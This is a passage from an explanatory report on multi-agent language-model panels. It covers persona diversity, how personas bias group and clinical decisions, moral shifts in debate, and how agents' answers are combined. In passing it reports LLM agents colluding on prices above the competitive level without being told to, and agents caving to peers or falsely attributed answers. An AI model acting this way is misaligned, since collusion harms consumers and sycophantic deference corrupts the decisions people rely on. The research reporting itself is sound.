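The personas also rated 131 moral scenarios from 1 to 5, which is the part of the study most relevant to a panel that makes decisions. Xiao and colleagues calculated how many of the five ratings a population effectively uses, as $1/\sum p^2$, where $p$ is the share of personas that chose each rating. If 90% choose one rating and 10% another, the result is 1.2. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.2, and its 1,144 personas all gave the same rating in 17 of the scenarios. CoSER-Llama-8B effectively used 4.3 ratings, although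 its personality answers were the most uniform of any model. In every model, the personas' political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings. A designer therefore can't assume that personas which differ on one task will differ on another, or that they will differ for the reasons written in their descriptions.

Xiao and colleagues did not test any general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The larger Qwen models collapsed at least as much as the smallest one, but that is weak evidence about the strongest models available today.

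Personas based on real people can also converge on one answer. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built characters from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey and had groups of 40 choose separately between several options. On average, 69% of a group chose the same option. When Özkan instead asked the model in a single call how the whole population would divide, the most popular option got 36%. Both figures come from a model, so the gap alone doesn't show which is more accurate. But when similar characters voted in a past election, 88.0% chose the largest party, which had actually won 42.6%. Özkan points out that the survey left out much of what decides a vote, such as identity and the appeal of a candidate. Supporters of two very different parties therefore had similar descriptions, which gave the personas little basis for voting differently.

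### Why longer descriptions soon stop helping

A natural response to collapse is to write richer personas. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested this with seven models and 100 open questions on subjects such as religion, gender politics and the ethics of AI. The same 20 fictional people appeared at four levels of detail:

1. a single sentence with an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher"
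2. name, age, race, gender and location as well
3. education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning as well, about 60 words in total
4. a life story of about 150 words on top of the profile

Yao wanted to measure opinions rather than style, so a model extracted the separate opinions from each answer and left out facts, advice and remarks about the persona. A program then calculated the average distance in meaning between all pairs of opinions.

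The occupation alone produced most of the gain in variety over a prompt without a persona. Adding name, age and similar details lowered variety in three of the seven models, the third level of detail changed almost nothing, and the life story brought some improvement. The occupation was also about two and a half times as effective as the best of several simple alternatives. Raising the temperature to 1.0 or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

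Yao suggests that a model given only an occupation has many associations to draw on, while each further attribute pushes it towards a stereotype. Consistent with this, Özkan found that adding a backstory to the survey characters lowered their fit with real survey answers by 10 to 11 points out of 100.

Adding more personas helped more than making them longer. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from the others. Some of this is chance, since two random halves of the answers to a plain prompt also differed by about 30%. Xiao and colleagues found that extra personas add little, but they measured ratings rather than kinds of opinion, and a new persona can raise a new argument while giving the same rating as everyone else. Yao's personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when the agents answered separately,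 but by only 15% in a group discussion.

Giving the software panel's agents a few one-sentence occupations is a reasonable way to collect considerations, such as accessibility or the support team's workload, before a decision. Yao's results don't show that the five agents would then vote differently.

### When agents are supposed to choose differently

A group sometimes does better when its members make different choices, such as when five agents search different parts of a program for faults. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make different choices without communicating. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. In one version of the task, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unknown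 partner, and in the third, for giving a different one.

The agreement rate is the probability that two participants give the same answer. If a model names Paris 50% of the time, Tokyo 30% and Rome 20%, two copies agree with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. The table shows the averages over twelve questions.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
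| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Language models are better than people at choosing the same answer as each other, but worse at choosing different ones. When they need to differ, they often write in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but two copies of the same model tend to pick the same obscure thing.

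Ballestero and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 14 of the models and 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of the human participants. The personas brought the models' agreement rates closer to the human ones, but the models still agreed far too often when they should have differed. When the partners ran on different models, adding personas didn't help them to differ and made them worse at matching. A designer who adds personas to a mixed-model group to make its choices more varied may therefore weaken coordination without gaining any variety.

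Giving the models an explicit procedure worked better. Two copies of a model agreed only 12% of the time when each first listed up to 100 valid answers and then had to pick one at random. On the software panel, the program that runs the agents can avoid the problem by assigning each agent its own files.

### When personas have raised accuracy

Personas have produced a few positive results. Du and colleagues saw a gain when they gave agents the personas of a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, but it was within the margin of error. In Yang and colleagues' study of group size, personas improved results when agents voted but worsened them when agents debated.

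Ji's experiment is more informative because it shows what the better prompt changed. An optimisation program examined the panel's failures and wrote new versions of the three persona prompts. The best version changed the sceptic's prompt and raised accuracy on the 120 new examples from 53.3% to 59.2%. Seven wrong answers became right, and no right answers became wrong. On a second set of 120 examples, accuracy rose by 5.0 points. Ji still calls the result exploratory. The chosen version was the best of seven, and accuracy differed by about 3.3 points between repeated runs of the unchanged panel.

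The rewritten prompt told the sceptic to accept paraphrases and direct inferences, and to answer "not supported" instead of abstaining when support was missing. In all seven cases that the new prompt corrected, the old panel had abstained, which counted as an error. The persona was a sceptic in both versions, so the improvement came from a clearer rule for doubtful cases.

Bertalanič and Fortuna used a similar prompt when they got one carefully prompted Qwen agent to match a team of ten on exam questions. Both prompts changed what the agent did by telling it how to work or making it responsible for checking. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* also describes assigning a stance, such as arguing for or against a claim, as a more mature way to control agents than assigning a personality.

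Giving an agent a different duty does not always help, however. Ji's domain expert had a different duty and still failed together with the advocate. The careful prompt also hurt Ministral on maths, and giving each debating agent a different method of reasoning lowered scores on the text questions of M3MAD-Bench. Different duties and methods are promising, but so few results are positive that the company has to measure whether they work on its own changes.

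### Two persona sets for the software panel

The table shows two ways to fill the five seats. All agents use the same model, receive the same material and answer "approve" or "hold".

| Seat | Likely to be redundant | More likely to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are a senior engineer with 20 years of experience. | Work through each changed function with an empty, a very large and a malformed input. |
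| 2 | You are a meticulous engineer who loves detail. | List everything the description promises and find the line that does it. |
| 3 | You are a thoughtful team leader. | Find the changed lines that no test runs and work out how they could fail. |
| 4 | You are a security-minded engineer. | Follow every piece of user input to the place where the program uses it and look for missing checks. |
| 5 | You are a constructive sceptic. | (The plain question, with no addition.) |

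The left-hand agents have different characters but no reason to look at different things. The right-hand prompts give instructions without saying who the agent is. The company can also test the right-hand prompts with a job title at the start, and leave the title out if it makes no difference.

The company can compare the two sets on the 300 past changes for which it knows the right decision. It already has 15 answers to each change from the plain prompt, which it collected to choose the panel's size. Running both persona sets once takes another 3,000 calls, which cost $750. The agents should answer separately, since after a discussion they may agree only because they have read each other's reviews.

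The results for three pairs of agents might look like this. Each agent is wrong on 60 of the 300 changes.

| Pair | Both wrong | Different answers | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the plain prompt | 45 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Two agents from the left-hand set | 44 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Two agents from the right-hand set | 24 | 72 | 0.25 |

The 15 plain answers form 105 pairs, which show how much the overlap varies by chance. If some plain pairs also share 44 errors or fewer, the company has no evidence that the left-hand personas changed anything except the wording. An overlap of 24 would be a real difference if no plain pair has an overlap nearly that low.

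As with a weaker model, a low correlation between agents' errors isn't enough to show that a persona helps. An agent that holds every change is wrong only about sound changes, so it shares few errors with an agent that approves too much. The company should count wrong approvals and wrong holds separately. If a persona prevents ten wrong approvals but causes ten wrong holds, it has probably only made the agent stricter, which the company could achieve by requiring more votes before a release. If it prevents ten wrong approvals and causes only two wrong holds, the agent is finding faults that it misses with the plain prompt.

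The last comparison is between the whole panel's decisions and those of five plain copies. The voting rule matters here as much as it did for Ji's sceptic. If only the agent in seat 4 notices a missing check on user input, the other four outvote it and the faulty change goes live. Letting any single "hold" stop a release would prevent this, but if each agent wrongly holds 5% of sound changes, independently of the others, the panel would hold 23% of them. A compromise is to let a single "hold" stop the release only if the agent supplies a test that the changed code fails.

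## How personas and instructions change what a group decides

Personas that fail to make agents independent can still tilt a group's decisions, because they may push every agent in the same direction. On the software panel, a warning against needless delays could make all five agents readier to approve. Discussion can shift decisions too, and many experiments change the prompt and add a discussion at the same time. Suppose the company measures how often its agents approve borderline changes:

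| | Agents answer alone | Agents discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40% | 46% |
| Prompt with a warning against delays | 55% | 72% |

Discussion alone adds 6 points, and the warning alone adds 15. Together they add 32, 11 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the agents keep reminding each other of the warning. A researcher who compared only the 40% with the 72% couldn't tell how much of the change came from the prompt and how much from the discussion.

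### A clinical panel with four kinds of chair

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) changed the prompt and kept the rest of the group fixed. Seven agents simulated a hospital department and discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck puts pressure on the spinal cord. Five agents reported the case, its risks and the prospects of treatment without surgery. A deputy then proposed options, and the chair alone decided whether to operate immediately, order more tests first, treat without surgery or postpone.

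The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once and replayed them word for word in every run. They varied only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. One chair had no persona. The consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions and revise its plan if an objection had merit. The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and reject objections briskly. The avoidant chair had to magnify the risks, look for more evidence and shift the decision onto the family. Each chair decided every case three times.

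| Chair | Operate now | More tests first | Surgery intended | Cases where all three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 42% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

"Surgery intended" includes decisions to test first if the chair judged surgery necessary or expected the tests to lead to it. The personas therefore mostly changed when the chair chose to operate. The autocratic chair ordered 0.7 tests per run, the chair without a persona 2.8 and the avoidant chair 5.1. The avoidant persona also affected the medical judgment, since that chair considered surgery necessary in 53% of its decisions, compared with 93% for the chair without a persona.

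On ten of the cases, Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model for the chair and deputy, and again with reworded prompts. The autocratic persona raised the share of decisions to operate now by 30 points in one repeat and 50 in the other, and the avoidant persona lowered it by 50 points in both. Swapping the model shifted each chair's share by only 3 to 20 points. With one run per case, this comparison is rough, but the direction of both persona effects is clear. These effects come from the chair and deputy together, because the deputy was prompted to soften its disagreement with an autocratic chair and raised 1.0 objections per run instead of 3.4.

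### Why steadier decisions can be worse

A persona can make a chair more consistent across repeated runs while also changing what it decides. This matters because some developers of clinical systems treat agreement between runs as a sign of reliability. The autocratic chair's three runs disagreed on 15% of cases and the avoidant chair's on 10%, the two lowest rates among the four chairs, compared with 50% for the chair without a persona. But the autocratic chair's decisions to operate now also rose by 37 percentage points, and the avoidant chair's fell by 55.

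A chair that nearly always gives the same answer will agree with itself whatever the case. If the autocratic chair ignored the patient and picked "operate now" at random 93.3% of the time and "more tests" 6.7% of the time, three runs would all agree with probability

$$0.933^3 + 0.067^3 \approx 0.81$$

The observed 85% is only about four points higher than expected by chance. The chair without a persona agreed with itself less often, but its agreement was 25 points above its own chance level. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.31 for both the chair without a persona and the avoidant chair, and 0.20 for the other two, though these differences could be luck. So the decisions became steadier because almost all of them went to one option, and there is no sign that the chairs told cases apart more consistently.

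This can do harm. Suppose the software panel has a chair and reviews 100 changes, of which 70 are sound and 30 are faulty. A plain chair has an 80% chance of judging each change correctly, and its errors vary from run to run, so three runs all agree on only 52% of the changes. An impatient chair approves everything, including the 30 faulty changes, so its runs always agree.

The plain chair holds 14 sound changes and approves 6 faulty ones, while the impatient chair approves all 30 faulty ones. At the costs used earlier, $20 for a needless delay and $500 for a faulty release, the plain chair's mistakes cost $3,280 and the impatient chair's $15,000. The company can also reduce the plain chair's mistakes from 20 to about 10 by running it three times and taking the majority decision, but doing the same with the impatient chair changes nothing.

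Bai and colleagues had no list of correct decisions, so they measured "bias" as a departure from the decisions of the chair without a persona, which may themselves be wrong. Still, one of their cases illustrates the danger. A 75-year-old man's walking had been getting worse for two years. Brain scans suggested hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid, and neck scans showed moderate narrowing. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs, while the autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. His real doctors also did that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse, and a year later they put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

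### Personality traits and rules of conduct

The prompts in these experiments gave the chair rules, and it unsurprisingly followed many of them. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of each persona that described only character. The autocratic version, for example, described a chair who tied its self-esteem to being right and tended to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. These prompts didn't mention surgery, tests or the patient's family.

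Character alone still moved the decisions a long way. The autocratic chair chose to operate now in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, which is 57% and 76% of the shifts that the rules had produced. Other behaviour appeared only when a rule called for it:

| Behaviour | No persona | Persona as rules | Persona as traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair leaves a warning sign unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
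| Autocratic chair's plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair brings the family into the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

All three behaviours would break a norm of medical practice. The researchers suggest that the models' safety training may suppress these behaviours unless the prompt asks for them directly, but they did not test this.

A description such as "a decisive leader who hates loose ends" could therefore raise the software panel's approval rate, even without any mention of approvals. Reading the prompt isn't enough to rule this out.

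The department also had a safeguard worth copying, in which the program gave the chair a list of the warning signs relevant to the decision and the chair had to answer each one. Even the autocratic chair with rules acted on 76% of these signs, compared with 96% for the chair without a persona. Only nine cases had such signs, so the difference could be due to chance. The autocratic chair's neglect of warnings was clearer when the count also included those that appeared only in the transcript.

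### Roles that outweigh payoffs

When agents simulate parties with opposing interests, an agent's persona can conflict with its incentives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, and a table listed every player's payoff for each of the 16 possible combinations.

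A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise its payoff by changing only its own action. If the industrialist would get 7 instead of 1 by switching to pollution while the others keep their actions, the combination in which it produces cleanly is not an equilibrium.

In 41 of the 53 scenarios, all four players choosing the green action was an equilibrium, as when a heavy carbon tax wipes out the profits from pollution. In the other 12, all four choosing the opposite action was an equilibrium, as when a trade embargo makes clean production impossible. The agents had either a persona or none, and saw either the payoff table or only a description of the situation. They chose once, without seeing each other's choices, so any difference comes from the prompts rather than from interaction.

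Agents with personas almost never reached the polluting equilibrium with any of the four models, even when they saw the payoffs. The table shows how often agents without personas reached an equilibrium.

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Polluting scenarios, payoffs hidden | Polluting scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | about 0% | 65% |
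| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | about 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that agents follow their payoffs only if they see them and have no persona, and that even then only the Qwen models do. The results in the green scenarios make this doubtful. An agent that had started to follow its payoffs should do well in both kinds of scenario, but Qwen2.5-32B almost stopped reaching an equilibrium in the green ones. It may have misread a table with 64 numbers, or shifted towards the selfish-looking action whether or not that raised its payoff. The prompt without a persona also told agents to act strategically, which could have encouraged such a shift.

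The measure is also strict, because a single agent can prevent an equilibrium. If each of the four agents independently follows its payoff 80% of the time, all four do so in only 41% of runs. The rate could be near zero even if the industrialist pollutes for profit every time, because the activist might always campaign, even when that lowers its payoff.

The safer conclusion is that persona and payoff information together can change the outcome completely, and that models react to it very differently. The wording of the personas matters too. Across seven versions, each scenario had 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes on average, and some had up to five. If a company uses such a simulation to predict how real stakeholders will act, the results may mostly reflect how it described them. The models tested were small and date from 2023 to 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

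### Moral judgments alone and in groups

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether discussion changes the moral judgments of six models. A utilitarian judges an action by the total good it does, even if it harms someone. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and the reasoning models Qwen3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, an agent rated how acceptable a decision in a moral dilemma was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each rated the decision privately.

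In personal dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly to save others, groups found the harm more acceptable than single agents did. In impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as when someone flips a switch, groups' ratings did not differ significantly from those of single agents. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

The statistical model expresses the shift as $\beta$, where being in a group multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by $e^\beta$. For personal dilemmas, $\beta$ was 0.594, so the odds rose by a factor of 1.8. If a single agent rates an action 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group member does so about 44% of the time. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3, which would raise the 30% to 69%. The shift for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three.

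One published discussion shows how ratings can climb. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will take both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first agent rates handing over one child at 2, and the second answers with 3. The first then moves to 4, partly because of the second agent's arguments, and the second moves to 5. Both end the discussion at 6, and the first gives a 7 in its private rating. The agents raise few new considerations after the early turns. They mostly praise each other's reasoning and discuss whether a slightly higher score might be justified.

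The proposed causes are less certain than the shift itself. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which human groups became more utilitarian because they paid more attention to consequences. They suggest that groups of some language models instead become more impartial between strangers and people close to them, and that groups of other models become more willing to break moral norms. The evidence for impartiality is contradictory, because the paper's text reports an overall increase but the estimates for five of the six models are negative. Willingness to accept direct harm rose in five of the six, which fits the norm-breaking explanation better.

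The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of group discussion from the effect of the prompt. The solo prompt asked for a private argument and a score, while the group prompt told agents to work towards a consensus and adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. Group members also had six rounds to reconsider, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's maths experiments showed that private revision alone can change answers a great deal. It would help to also test a single agent that receives the group prompt and a single agent that revises its own rating for six rounds.

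### Moral judgments with the prompt held fixed

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first of these problems by giving single agents and groups the same prompt. Even an agent answering alone was told that it belonged to a group and should consider the others' responses. The single agents rated 90 statements about two parts of utilitarian thinking: accepting harm for a greater good and caring equally about everyone. Groups of six, either copies of one model or one agent from each of six models, discussed the same statements for four rounds.

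For most models, the group's ratings differed from those of the single agents, so interaction itself has an effect. But the groups tended to move towards whichever end of the scale they already favoured, not always towards the utilitarian end. For example, a group whose members start at 5 might end at 6, and one that starts at 3 might end at 2. This supports the claim that moral judgments can change in groups, but it doesn't confirm the particular shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found.

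The wording of the questions also had large effects on both single agents and groups. Erisken and colleagues reversed each statement and the answer scale together, so that a consistent agent would give the same number. For example, they changed a question about whether it is right to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions into one about whether it is right to let the millions suffer rather than run the experiment. Most models' ratings on harm shifted a lot, sometimes across the neutral point. A moral leaning measured with one set of questions may therefore partly reflect their wording.

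Personas had only small effects in this study. One possible reason is that the group's answer was an average over six agents, whereas the clinical chair decided alone. An instruction to one influential agent did matter. When a supervisor that relayed messages also had orders to talk the others out of their first answers, the share of responses that gave agreement with peers as the reason rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. (Another language model classified the reasons, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.)

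*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested newer models on 78 moral dilemmas. An agent first rated a dilemma from 1 to 7. Three copies of the same model then argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and the agent rated the dilemma again. The five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on average kept their first answer when two of the three peers opposed it. When all three opposed it, these models gave it up in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two weaker models.

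Agents in these experiments moved more readily towards positions close to their own. After a single argument for a rating up to two points away, they closed 30% to 50% of the gap. When the rating was four or more points away, they closed only 7% to 24%. This may explain how two agents can move from a rating of 2 to 6 one point at a time, although either would probably have resisted a direct argument for 6.

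If a group mixes models, its moral judgment also depends on which model changes its verdict more often. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates between pairs of models about who was at fault in everyday conflicts. Before any discussion, GPT judged the person in question not at fault in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, and Claude and Gemini did so in 51% to 56%. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of the dilemmas and its partner did so in 0.6%, so the pair's consensus was nearly always the partner's first verdict.

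### Small changes in wording

The weight an agent gives an opinion can depend on whose opinion it is told it is. In another experiment, Wang and Koch told models that a rating they had not chosen was their own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o adopted the rating in 91% of trials when it was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. On a smaller set of dilemmas, removing the word "your" from the sentence about the model's own answer reduced the rate from 80.6% to 13.3%. Newer models are less easily misled, and GPT-5.4 adopted a false "previous answer" only 12% of the time. A program that passes messages between agents should still label correctly who said what.

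*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, first released in 2024) is an early demonstration from economics. Its agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market and soon reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. The models are now several generations old, so the study doesn't show what a current agent would charge, but it is a reason to test the wording of a pricing agent's instructions.

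Instructions can also make agents take each other into account. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game in which agents could not talk and got minimal feedback on the group's result. Personas gave the agents stable differences in behaviour. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement each other. All the agents played in groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompts.

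When each agent holds different evidence, its persona may determine whether it shares that evidence. *Agent Sociodrama* (Qi, Zhang and Yoon, 2026) built groups from five personas: balanced, dominant, analytical, agreeable and reserved. After each set of runs, a language model read the transcripts, looked for agents that had stayed silent or dominated the discussion, and assigned new personas. On one task with divided evidence, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 100%, with the same model and the same private information. The search stopped once the group reached its target score, so part of the rise could be luck, and the new personas need to be tested on fresh problems. Still, a reserved agent could plausibly cause a group to fail by never mentioning the decisive fact, and its persona is easy to change.

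The software company can check its own instructions on the 300 past changes. It writes each instruction in three ways that should mean the same thing, and all five agents judge every change once with each version. At 25 cents a call, this costs $1,125. As with personas, the company should count wrong approvals and wrong holds separately, in case a version only makes the panel more lenient. Repeating the test with discussion fills in the other column of the table at the start of this section and shows whether discussion amplifies the tilt.

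## Combining the agents' answers by vote, discussion or a chair

The same models can do well or badly depending on how a program combines their answers. Maryanskyy gave 42 open-ended tasks to a team of three models from different developers (Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and compared the team's final text with one answer from Claude Opus alone. When the members voted among themselves, the team did no better than chance. When a panel of other models picked the best answer, the team won 81% of the comparisons. When another model merged the three answers into a new text, the team won 18%.

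Mixing models made no difference when the agents voted, but it did harm when their answers were merged into one text. A finding about diversity therefore holds only for the method of combining answers that was tested.

### How good a selector has to be

Suppose the software company wants its agents to repair faulty changes instead of just holding them. Three agents each write a repair, and a selector picks one. Maryanskyy describes such a team with two numbers: $M$, the average quality of all its answers, and $O$, the average quality of the best answer in each set. If the answers that the selector picks have an average quality of $Q$, the quality of the selector itself is

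$$s = \frac{Q - M}{O - M}$$

A selector that picks at random has $s = 0$, and one that always picks the best answer has $s = 1$.

Let $\mu$ be the average quality of the best single model. If the team's average is below $\mu$ but its best answers are above it, the team beats that model only when $s$ exceeds the threshold

$$s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

For example, the best model's repairs might average 80 points out of 100 and the mixed team's might average 72, while the best repair in each set averages 88. The threshold is then (80 − 72) / (88 − 72) = 0.5. A selector with $s = 0.75$ picks repairs that average 84 points. One with $s = 0.25$ picks repairs that average 76, so the company would do better to use the best model alone.

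These equations follow from the definition of $s$, so no experiment could refute them. The real assumption is that copies of one model give a selector nothing to choose from, which would make three copies no better than one. If copies do differ, and the best of three averages $C$, then a mixed team beats the copies only if

$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{(O - M) - (C - \mu)}$$

This assumes the selector is equally good with both teams. If $C$ is 84 in the example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Even a perfect selector can't make the mixed team better if the gap between the best and the average answer is as large among the copies as it is in the mixed team.

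The company can measure $s$ on past faults by having its engineers rate all three repairs for each fault. If the selector's picks average 82 points, $s$ is 10/16, or about 0.63. For software faults, the company may not need a model as the selector, since a program can run each repair against a set of tests.

### The evidence from 42 tasks

Maryanskyy's tasks covered coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, maths and logic, reasoning, science and summarisation. Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model acted as the selecting panel, and the same three models then scored every team's final text against the single answer from Opus. This favours the teams whose text the panel had selected, because the judges were partly scoring their own choices. Maryanskyy therefore repeated the scoring with two models that had selected nothing. (A third one called 99.6% of comparisons a tie.)

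| Team | Aggregator | Wins, first judges | Wins, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | selecting panel | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | selecting panel | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of Opus | selecting panel | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | vote among the three | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | one merged text | 17.9% | 31.2% |

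The effects shrank by more than half, but the mixed teams with a selecting panel stayed ahead. The independent judges called every comparison for the three copies of Opus a tie, which supports the assumption that copies give a selector nothing to choose between on tasks like these. The assumption fails in arithmetic, where Choi, Zhu and Li found that voting helped copies of a small model a lot because their answers differed.

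The vote may have failed because each agent chose among three answers, including its own. If every agent votes for its own answer, the result is a three-way tie and the program picks one at random.

It is less certain that the panel recognised better answers. Its three judges hardly agreed beyond chance about the mixed team (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10). Claude Sonnet preferred the team's text to the single answer in 96% of comparisons, while the DeepSeek model did so in 60%. The experiment also compared the team only with Opus. If the judges like Gemini's answers more than those of Opus, a program that always used Gemini would win too, without any variety or selection. The experiment did not measure $s$ directly. An earlier pilot on eight tasks put the threshold at 0.57 (margin of error 0.48 to 0.65), but that figure applies only to those teams and tasks.

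The best team in the table included the weakest model, Claude Haiku, and cost 40% as much as the team with GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy suggests that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. But swapping in Haiku also removed GPT-5.4's answers, which could explain the gain equally well. Maryanskyy also had not planned this comparison in advance.

### Several answers from one strong model

Merging answers has worked better elsewhere. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged different models in layers. Each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. Their mixture of freely available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. In this test, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers with GPT-4's reference answers.

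Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the mixture needed different models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, samples the best model several times and has an aggregator merge the answers. WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of the six models they used, scored 53.1% alone. With the same aggregator, merging one answer from each model scored 59.1%, and merging six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7%.

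Maryanskyy's explanation is that merging doesn't select among the answers, so it falls below the threshold and variety hurts. The scores don't fit this well, because the mixture beat its best member and so cleared the threshold as the formula defines it. The assumption about copies fails here, since six answers from WizardLM scored 12.6 points higher than one.

The version of the threshold that allows copies to differ explains the result better. The six models average 37.3% on their own, about 16 points below WizardLM. Merging added about 22 points to the mixture's average and 13 to WizardLM's, so the mixture made up only part of the 16-point difference. Li, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 200 further experiments, where the quality and variety of the answers were both associated with better results, but quality mattered more.

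They also tested three small models, one specialising in general knowledge, one in code and one in maths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the general model merged six answers.

| Test | Best specialist, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
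| MATH (competition maths) | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

On code and maths, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. Even merging the maths specialist's own answers lowered its maths score, probably because the general model that merged them is worse at maths. When the maths specialist did the merging, the score was 69.8%, hardly better than for a single answer.

Self-MoA has an advantage in this comparison because Li, Lin and colleagues knew which model was best at each test. When they combined the three kinds of question into one test, no model was best at all three, and two mixtures beat Self-MoA, but by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. For questions this varied, a designer can have a program choose the models for each one. *RouteMoA* (2026) describes a small scoring model that predicts from the question alone which models will do well, so that only those have to answer.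 With a large pool of models, this gave better results than the ordinary mixture and cost 89.8% less.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would score differently. A more basic objection to merging is that a vote may do better when answers can be counted. On exam questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared a mixture built from copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a vote that used the same number of tokens. The mixture scored 7.2 points lower, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 11.8 points.

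### When discussion lowers accuracy

A selector chooses among finished answers, while a discussion changes them. Whether that helps depends on how often agents change in each direction. Let $a$ be the chance that one round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and $b$ the chance that it misleads a right one. If a share $p$ of the agents' answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

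$$p' = p + (1-p)a - pb$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy falls whenever it starts above

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, $p^*$ is 0.75. If 80% of the answers are right, a round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which adds 6 points, and turns 10% of the right ones wrong, which subtracts 8. Accuracy drops to 78%, then to 76.8% after a second round and 76.1% after a third, and keeps approaching 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%. Discussion therefore lowers the accuracy of any group that starts above 75%, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled.

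The company can measure both rates by running one round of discussion on its 300 past changes. Five agents give 1,500 answers before the round. If 1,200 of these are right and 120 of those 1,200 become wrong, $b$ is 0.1. If 90 of the 300 wrong answers become right, $a$ is 0.3.

The calculation treats both rates as constant, but real agents tend to follow the majority. A wrong agent is therefore less likely to correct itself when most of its peers share the error, and a right agent is less likely to switch to a wrong answer when its peers are right. As a result, the rates from one set of changes can be misleading for another set on which the agents' initial answers are much more or less accurate.

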